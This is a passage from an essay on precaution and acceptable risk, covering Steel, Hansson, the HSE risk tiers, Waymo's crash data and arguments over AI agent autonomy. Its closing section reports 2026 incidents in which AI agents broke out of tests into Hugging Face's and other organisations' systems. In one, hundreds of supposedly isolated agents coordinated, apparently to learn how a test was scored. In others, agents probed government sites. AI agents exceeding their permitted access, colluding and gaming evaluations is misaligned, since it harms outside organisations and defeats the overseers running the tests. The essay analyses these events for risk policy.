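Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has little downside and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, but real environmental policy usually involves hard tradeoffs. The pharmacy faces such a tradeoff. Maximin would select the agent with a pharmacist's review, whose worst case is 77 serious harms a year. But the managers care a lot whether the total is 77 or 40, so the second condition fails and Gardiner's rule doesn't apply. The rule is mainly useful for identifying cases where people can decide without probabilities, much like Hansson's unloaded pistol.

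### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel's own version covers more cases. He starts from the rule that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The user of the principle then specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and which precaution should follow. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the standard that recommends it must not also rule it out. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

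Steel applies this to a carbon tax. If the standard is that people should prevent any scientifically plausible catastrophe, climate change meets it, because it could severely harm many millions of people. He then asks whether the tax could also cause a catastrophe. He uses estimates that it would cost 1% to 3.5% of the world's economic output by 2050, and finds little reason to call that catastrophic. The standard therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it, which avoids Sunstein's contradiction. An immediate ban on all fossil fuels might fail the same test, because a sudden loss of heating, transport and fertiliser could plausibly kill millions. Steel mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq as another kind of case. If every standard low enough to justify a preemptive war would also rule out that war, the principle can't support it.

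Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Steel never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare an economic one with a medical one. This matters because 3.5% of today's world output is nearly $4 trillion a year, and a loss of that size could kill many people if it fell on the poor. If the threshold for a catastrophe is low enough, both warming and the tax meet it.

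The pharmacy example shows how much depends on the threshold for harm. A standard of avoiding any option that could plausibly cause serious harm rules out both the agent and the pharmacists, and fails the consistency test. If the threshold is instead more than 80 serious harms a year, the standard rules out only the unrestricted agent. This version is consistent and useful, but its result depends mostly on the number 80, which the managers have to take from the baseline.

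Steel also argues from history that regulation should become more precautionary. Slow responses to hazards such as asbestos have repeatedly led to serious harm, whereas many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved only mild measures, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, or none at all. This is good evidence about industrial pollution, but the estimates of deaths from slow drug approval favour less precaution, so the history may support a different burden of proof for medicines than for pollutants.

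### Innovation by default

Some writers would instead put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. The futurist Max More proposed this in the mid-2000s as the proactionary principle. He asks those people to rely on science rather than public fears, to count the benefits a restriction would destroy, and to deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones. Similarly, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear.

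The strongest argument for this view is that people learn by trying things. Nobody could have listed the uses of the internet before millions of people had access to it, and a developer who must prove the value and safety of every use in advance will never discover most of them. Many technologies that now make life safer were risky at first.

This approach works poorly when nobody can correct the harm afterwards. Asbestos fibres can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes them in. Britain banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999, but more than twenty years later over 2,000 people a year were still dying there of mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to it. Thierer makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harms, but he wants critics to show that a harm qualifies, and the conclusive evidence about asbestos came after people had been exposed.

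Making a company pay for damage afterwards also works badly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can earn $50 million from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the profit. But the company can lose no more than the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million and it has a financial incentive to go ahead. A law requiring insurance for the full $10 billion would remove that incentive, because no insurer would charge less than about $100 million.

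### Proof before sale and proof after harm

Legal systems use different presumptions in different areas. In the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had repeatedly asked the company applying to sell thalidomide in the United States for better evidence, and the drug was still unapproved there when the birth defects came to light.

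Most new products, such as ladders and toasters, need no such permission from a regulator before they go on sale, though the company must follow any safety standards that apply and may face a recall or a lawsuit if people get hurt. The difference makes sense because a buyer can see whether a ladder wobbles but can't tell whether a pill is slowly damaging the liver.

In chemical regulation, the burden of proof can determine whether a ban survives. In 1989, after years of study, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the ban, holding that the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. As Sunstein notes, the court also observed that many of the substitutes cause cancer, which is a legitimate point about countervailing risks. But if a regulator can fail to meet its burden on asbestos, it will probably fail on substances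 whose dangers are less well known. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In the European Union, by contrast, companies generally have to register safety data on a chemical before they can sell it in quantity.

### Tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

After one side has proved how large a risk is, someone still has to decide whether it is small enough to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, published its criteria in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its figures are for one person's risk of death per year.

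| Risk of death a year | Workers | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures are guidelines, but the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable is law. Since 1949, British courts have interpreted this duty to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

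For example, suppose each of a factory's 100 workers has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, and a machine guard that lasts ten years would halve that risk. The guard would prevent 100 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, and a guard that costs £300,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. The HSE has suggested that for workers, a cost may have to reach about three times the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate. By that measure, the employer must buy the guard at any price up to £600,000. The employer also has to prove in court that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

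This system combines several ideas that philosophers treat as rivals. The upper limit protects each person whatever the total benefits are, the middle range requires a comparison weighted towards safety, and the lower limit avoids arguments about trivial risks. But the lower limit has the same weakness that Lundgren and Stefánsson found in *de minimis* thresholds, because a risk that is negligible for each person can still kill many people in a large population. The HSE therefore has a separate guideline for large accidents, and considers an accident that could kill 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The guidelines contain no figure meant for a disaster that could kill millions.

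### Risk thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each agreed to define their own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

Most companies have chosen capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss a more direct kind, the risk threshold, which might state that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds better founded but harder to apply, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability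 thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk.

A company could work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. If it accepts an increase of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands, and expects ten groups a year to attempt one, its model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 10,000. The company would then have to decide which capabilities would do that, and no existing test can measure so small a change. Even large changes are hard to measure. In Murray and colleagues' malware study, experts' estimates of the increase from the models of the time ranged from five to ten percentage points. If the limit were seven, whether those models passed would depend on which estimate the company used.

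Koessler and colleagues' advice seems right for now, but a capability threshold can hide the judgment about acceptable risk inside a technical description. If a company writes down the level of risk it was aiming for, outsiders can at least object that the level is too high.

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them by design as far as technically feasible, add further measures for those it can't remove, and inform users about what remains. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "acceptable". The provider makes that judgment first, although regulators can challenge it. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models should set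 criteria in advance for accepting a risk, with a margin of safety, and go ahead only if the model meets them.

This flexibility makes sense for systems as different as a recruitment tool and a medical device. It also means two providers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as the officials at the lake did.

### When some people gain and others bear the risk

All these limits except the HSE's protection for individuals would allow a policy that harms a few people to benefit many. Hansson objects to deciding only by whether total benefits outweigh total risks. He describes a polluting industry in Sweden that benefits the whole country, while the people who live near it bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the benefit.

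Suppose a factory is worth £100 a year to each of a million people, and gives the 1,000 of them who live nearby an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. If each death is valued at £2 million, the total benefit is £100 million a year and the total harm is £2 million, but each neighbour gains £100 and bears a risk worth £2,000. The factory's owners could compensate all the neighbours for £2 million a year, or £2 for each person who benefits. When the total benefit exceeds the total harm by this much, compensation is cheap and withholding it is hard to justify. Under its guidelines, the HSE would go further and treat the risk as unacceptable, because it is ten times the limit for the public.

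Hansson contrasts risk analysis with economics, where one person's gain isn't supposed to outweigh another's loss. He overstates the difference, because many economists approve of a policy if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. But this strengthens his main complaint, since hypothetical compensation doesn't help the losers.

He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning one that stronger reasons can override. An analyst would then have to justify exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, not just the risk in general. He thinks that, exceptional cases aside, the justification should be that the exposure is in her own interest.

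But if everyone had to agree to every risk, almost nothing would be allowed. Driving puts pedestrians in slight danger, for example, so one pedestrian's refusal would close the roads. Giving everyone a veto would also favour whatever people already do. Patients at the pharmacy never agreed to the harm from waiting in the queue, so they could veto the present system as reasonably as others could veto the agent.

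Hansson accepts that an absolute right not to be put at risk would make society impossible. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he suggests that people can exchange risks fairly. You may endanger me slightly by driving if I may do the same to you and we both benefit from roads. More generally, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The factory's neighbours could object under this rule, because they bear a danger that others don't and get little in return.

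The rule is attractive but vague. A government could tell the neighbours that they benefit from hospitals that the factory's taxes pay for, and almost any risk might pass if the system is large enough. So the people affected need some say in what counts as a fair exchange. This is easier when each person can decide separately whether to take the risk. The pharmacy could tell patients about the agent and let each of them choose a pharmacist instead. Nobody can opt out of polluted air or the risks from superintelligence, and Olle Häggström raises the question of consent about the latter. People have to make such decisions collectively, and some will have to live with a risk they voted against.

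## Driverless cars, where the risks have been measured

The pharmacy's managers could only estimate how often their agent would make harmful errors, but researchers can count crashes for at least one driverless car company. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in more than ten American cities, and publishes how far they drive in the five areas it uses for its safety comparisons.

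### From a count to a comparison

Infobae reports that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars between March and September 2026. An opponent who cites that number as a reason to take the cars off the road has better evidence than a mere possibility, because the crashes happened. But the number doesn't show how far the cars drove, how bad the crashes were, or how many crashes human drivers would have had.

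Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace they cover about 100 million miles in six months, so 797 crashes come to about eight per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in four of Waymo's cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. These figures make the cars look about twice as dangerous as human drivers.

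They look that way because the two counts cover different events. Infobae describes the federal count as including any physical contact, but the rule has been narrower since June 2025. According to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, a company must report even trivial damage if its car strikes something. If another vehicle strikes its car, the company can leave out a minor crash with damage of $1,000 or less. Human drivers report far less, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they don't report half of all crashes to the police.

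Crash counts are also misleading when a fleet is growing. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, while Waymo was adding many more cars. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of this year's 186 crashes, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. The article also reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six this year. That drop probably overstates the improvement, because the 2025 rule removed many minor crashes from the records.

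### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

To get around these differences, Waymo compares only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Its figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
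| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The company builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's own record gives the second kind of rate, and comparing it with the first would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.
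3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since human crash rates are higher on dense city streets.
4. For the "any injury" row, it raises the human figure because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because the 32% is a national estimate and may not hold in each city. Without that step, the human figure falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower.

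The serious-injury figure has no such correction, but it depends on very few crashes. Waymo had about three, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%. Waymo's count could rise, though, because the company relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

Waymo has a stake in the result. It has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, but its staff chose the benchmark, so a check by other people using a different benchmark is valuable.

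### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues did such a check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They removed minor crashes from the companies' total rather than adding unreported ones to the human total. They started with every federal report from July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases where a person was driving. Then they read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

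Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles.

| 2021–2024 | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

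Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a plausible range of 60% to 75% after allowing for chance. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The apparent exception is Austin, where Waymo had two crashes and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, one more or fewer would have changed the result a lot. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and calculates that it had 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

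San Francisco is more informative, because the two studies give different crash rates for human drivers there. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its benchmark for injury crashes nearly matches the IIHS figure in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco it is about 4.6 per million miles, against 1.3 in the IIHS data. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use, while Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service in a dense city, but using the IIHS rate with the same correction for unreported crashes would lower its claimed reduction in injury crashes there from 90% to about 64%.

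The IIHS method also has weaknesses, because the researchers had to judge severity from short descriptions, many of them partly redacted. They counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars, which makes their estimate cautious.

### Objections to the comparison

Neither study covers freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit.

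Waymo's cars are also often empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had no one inside to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Waymo argues that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good argument, but empty trips also add traffic. If a robotaxi drove two miles for every human mile it replaced, it would have 1.34 injury crashes for every 3.77 in the human benchmark, so the benefit would be smaller but still large.

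The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right baseline for estimating how a city's injuries would change if Waymo replaced typical driving, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a benchmark based on sober, attentive driving. Nobody can calculate that benchmark directly, because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all serious crashes while driving almost none of the miles, the benchmark for serious crashes would fall from 58 to 29, compared with about three for Waymo.

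Other critics argue that comparing new, sensor-filled cars with an ageing fleet of human-driven ones mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on averages at all. According to Infobae, he says company dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. He has also long argued that a fleet could have a good average and still drive negligently in particular situations, or shift danger from passengers onto pedestrians. The data so far show little sign of such a shift. Waymo calculates 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer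 that injure cyclists. The IIHS study found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but it included only three of them. Averages can't show whether the cars drive negligently in particular situations.

### What the data can't yet show about deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

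3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, it would need 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, as Waymo (2026) reports, and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, but they included fatal crashes. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was one of several vehicles in a San Francisco crash that killed a person. In September 2025, according to the Arizona Daily Star, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove away. The Waymos don't appear to have been at fault in either crash, but the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver wasn't at fault.

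As a rough comparison, human drivers in the IIHS data had 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had only those two, that is encouraging, but human drivers averaging six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

The drop in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths will fall too, because speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause both. But injury rates wouldn't reveal a rare software fault that killed people without first causing many serious injuries.

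### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves examined the danger of waiting too long to allow driverless cars. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested these policies under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly every short-run case and in every long-run case, and in many of the long-run cases it saved over half a million more.

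Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the safer cars will arrive in ten years either way, using the less safe ones in the meantime would save 4,000 lives. If experience on the road helps engineers improve the cars sooner, early use would save more.

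However, a backlash after those ten years would cancel the 4,000 lives saved if it kept all driverless cars off the road for a little over 13 months. Backlashes have followed crashes before. Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise made matters worse by failing to report the crash fully to regulators.

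A second objection comes from Kalra's own earlier work. If proving a modest reduction in deaths takes billions of miles, nobody can know before deployment that a car is 10% safer, so a regulator following the permissive policy might allow cars that are 10% more dangerous. The model also adds up lives regardless of whose they are.

Waymo's injury record is already within the range that the stricter policies require. The company estimates that its cars now prevent one serious crash every eight days, assuming that people would otherwise drive the same miles.

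### Faults that an average hides

In early 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica at about 6 miles per hour, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, the car had braked from 17 miles per hour, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If this is right, the car did better than an attentive human would have. But the comparison comes from Waymo's own model, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

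Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who wants people to judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right that one crash is almost no evidence about the overall crash rate, though it can reveal a specific fault that can't be seen in the rate.

School buses are the clearest example. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymos driving past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Nobody was hurt, so the injury figures don't include these cases. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year by some estimates, so the cars may not be worse than people. But every car in the fleet runs the same software and can repeat the same mistake. Waymo issued a recall to update the software, but the district reported further violations afterwards.

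The comparison leaves out some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that mistakenly drove onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, and the company counts only crashes in which something touches its own car. That counting rule matches how police records treat human drivers, but it misses crashes between other vehicles that a Waymo causes by stopping in the wrong place.

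Such errors seem to be uncommon. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and when the Waymo made a mistake, the mistake was almost always excessive caution.

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because its cars needed to handle construction zones better. The Arizona Daily Star found no federal reports of Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix. Waymo therefore acted on a known weakness before it showed up in the city's crash data, as a company should during a staged rollout.

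### What regulators ask companies to report

American regulators monitor driverless cars mostly through crash reports. NHTSA cautions in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it doesn't adjust the counts for distance, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Of the companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report monthly mileage, and IIHS president David Harkey warns that the present system can't keep up with a large expansion.

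NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged in May 2026. It declined to require reports of near misses, arguing that they would increase the burden on companies, and it describes the order as an early warning of defects. Companies could easily report mileage, since they already record it. Without it, the public can't tell whether a fleet has more crashes because it is dangerous or because it is large.

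California has started to deal with bad driving by driverless cars that doesn't end in a crash. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Cities have less power, because a state commission decides where robotaxis may operate. San Diego's council voted in September to ask for a say in that decision, partly because of worries about emergency vehicles.

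### Why people want machines to be much safer

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked people in China what level of risk they would accept from human-driven and driverless cars. The answers implied that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be accepted. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons in American surveys and found that people distrust algorithms and that most think they drive more safely than average. Someone who believes this will see little benefit in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

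Some drivers are much safer than the typical driver, though most can't be. Suppose a sober, attentive person has a quarter of the average rate of serious crashes. A driverless car that is 10% safer than average would have 3.6 times that person's rate. A car with Waymo's measured rate, about a twentieth of the average, would have a fifth of that person's rate.

People may also blame a driverless car that did nothing wrong. In three experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Julian De Freitas and colleagues described accidents in which one vehicle was not at fault. Participants held its maker more liable when the vehicle was driverless, because they paid more attention to it and imagined how it might have avoided the crash. That could explain some of the alarm over the San Francisco death, in which other vehicles hit an empty Waymo. But when Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described cars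 in which a person and a computer shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more.

People may demand more safety from driverless cars partly because of omission bias, but there are also better reasons to hold the cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. Pedestrians didn't choose to share the road with test vehicles, one faulty update can affect thousands of cars at once, and a company's safety estimate may be wrong. It is sensible to require a safety margin based on the size of these dangers. Requiring zero crashes would keep human drivers on the road and lead to far more injuries.

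### Which cars and which roads

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo's own figures suggest the same for Austin and Atlanta, but no independent study has yet had enough miles to check them. The evidence is weaker for freeways, where the company has published little data, and there is hardly any evidence about driving in snow.

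The result also doesn't carry over to other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't say which fleet crashed more often. Tesla's robotaxis don't use lidar, the laser sensors on Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe they are. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best of these systems crash less often than people do, but that nobody can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

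If Waymo proposes service on a city's ordinary streets, the city therefore needs a specific reason to refuse, such as ice or an unresolved problem with school buses. A new company without a public safety record should have to start with few cars and publish its mileage from the first day.

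## AI agents that act on real computer systems

Researchers can count the crashes and miles of Waymo's cars, which all do much the same job. Anyone deciding whether to use an AI agent has less evidence, because agents do many different jobs and companies rarely publish how often their agents make mistakes. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because developers replace the underlying models every few months.

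### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people increases as they hand over more control to an AI agent. The paper comes from Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026. It divides AI systems into five levels by what the model decides. The table's examples about a company's invoices are invented.

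| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises an invoice |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | It sends the invoice to one of two queues |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | It looks up the supplier's account |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It checks, queries and files the invoice with approved tools |
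| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to process the invoices |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level. They collected claims about agents from research papers, news articles and product marketing, and sorted them under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked how the benefits and risks change as the agent becomes more autonomous.

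The concern about accuracy rests on studies in which language models gave inconsistent or false answers. Such mistakes can add up over a long task. An agent with a 1% chance of a serious, unnoticed mistake at each step has about a 40% chance of making at least one in 50 steps.

Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about safety and security mostly on what could happen. An agent with access to a bank account could empty it, an agent that writes its own code could get around a safeguard, and several harmless actions could combine into a harmful one. These harms are all plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how often any of them happens.

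In 1980, American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake. This false alarm is evidence that automatic systems fail and that a human check can prevent a disaster. But it is a single case in which the danger was nuclear war, so it is weak evidence about whether a person should approve every step of an agent that tidies spreadsheets.

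Mitchell and colleagues' most important claim is that full autonomy has no clear benefit. If it has none, the mere possibility of harm is enough reason to avoid it, as in Hansson's example of the unloaded pistol. But they don't compare what multi-step and fully autonomous agents achieve, and they acknowledge that agents can become more helpful and efficient as autonomy increases.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways, which rule out different systems. The introduction describes an agent that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while the list of levels requires only that it write and run new code. A coding agent that writes a test and runs it on an isolated copy of a project is fully autonomous under the second definition but not the first. The paper's argument is much stronger under the first, because few users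 need an agent that can exceed the limits they set.

### The case for ordinary risk management

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI a tool like electricity or the internet, which people can control without drastic policies. They argue that companies that build and use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that regulators should step in where market pressure isn't enough.

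Part of their case is that factories took nearly 40 years to get much productivity from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Organisations also have good reason to be slow when mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the infection.

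Narayanan and Kapoor also offer some evidence that carelessness is bad for business. Among driverless car companies, Waymo was cautious and took the lead, while Uber and Cruise had worse safety records and gave up. They think safety contributed to this, which is plausible, though a few companies are a small sample. They admit that market pressure did much less to make social media safe, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Harms from agents could also be hard to trace if a wrong entry in a database goes unnoticed for months.

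Other parts of the case are predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make a system prove itself in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, so its makers shut it down and redesign it. Sensible organisations would act this way, but that isn't evidence that every organisation will.

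Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. "AI as Normal Technology" calls this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison is good, and it supports investigating the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

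Since nobody can foresee every harm, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing to limit damage and recover from it, which they call resilience. They would strengthen computer security, fund early warning systems and require companies to report accidents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against the "false comfort of prediction". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology's effects can arrive gradually even if it is unlike earlier technologies. This is right, because slow adoption delays a harm and gives people more time to prepare, but does not make the harm itself less severe.

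### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

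Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

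The year's incidents also include access to a Medicare portal. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

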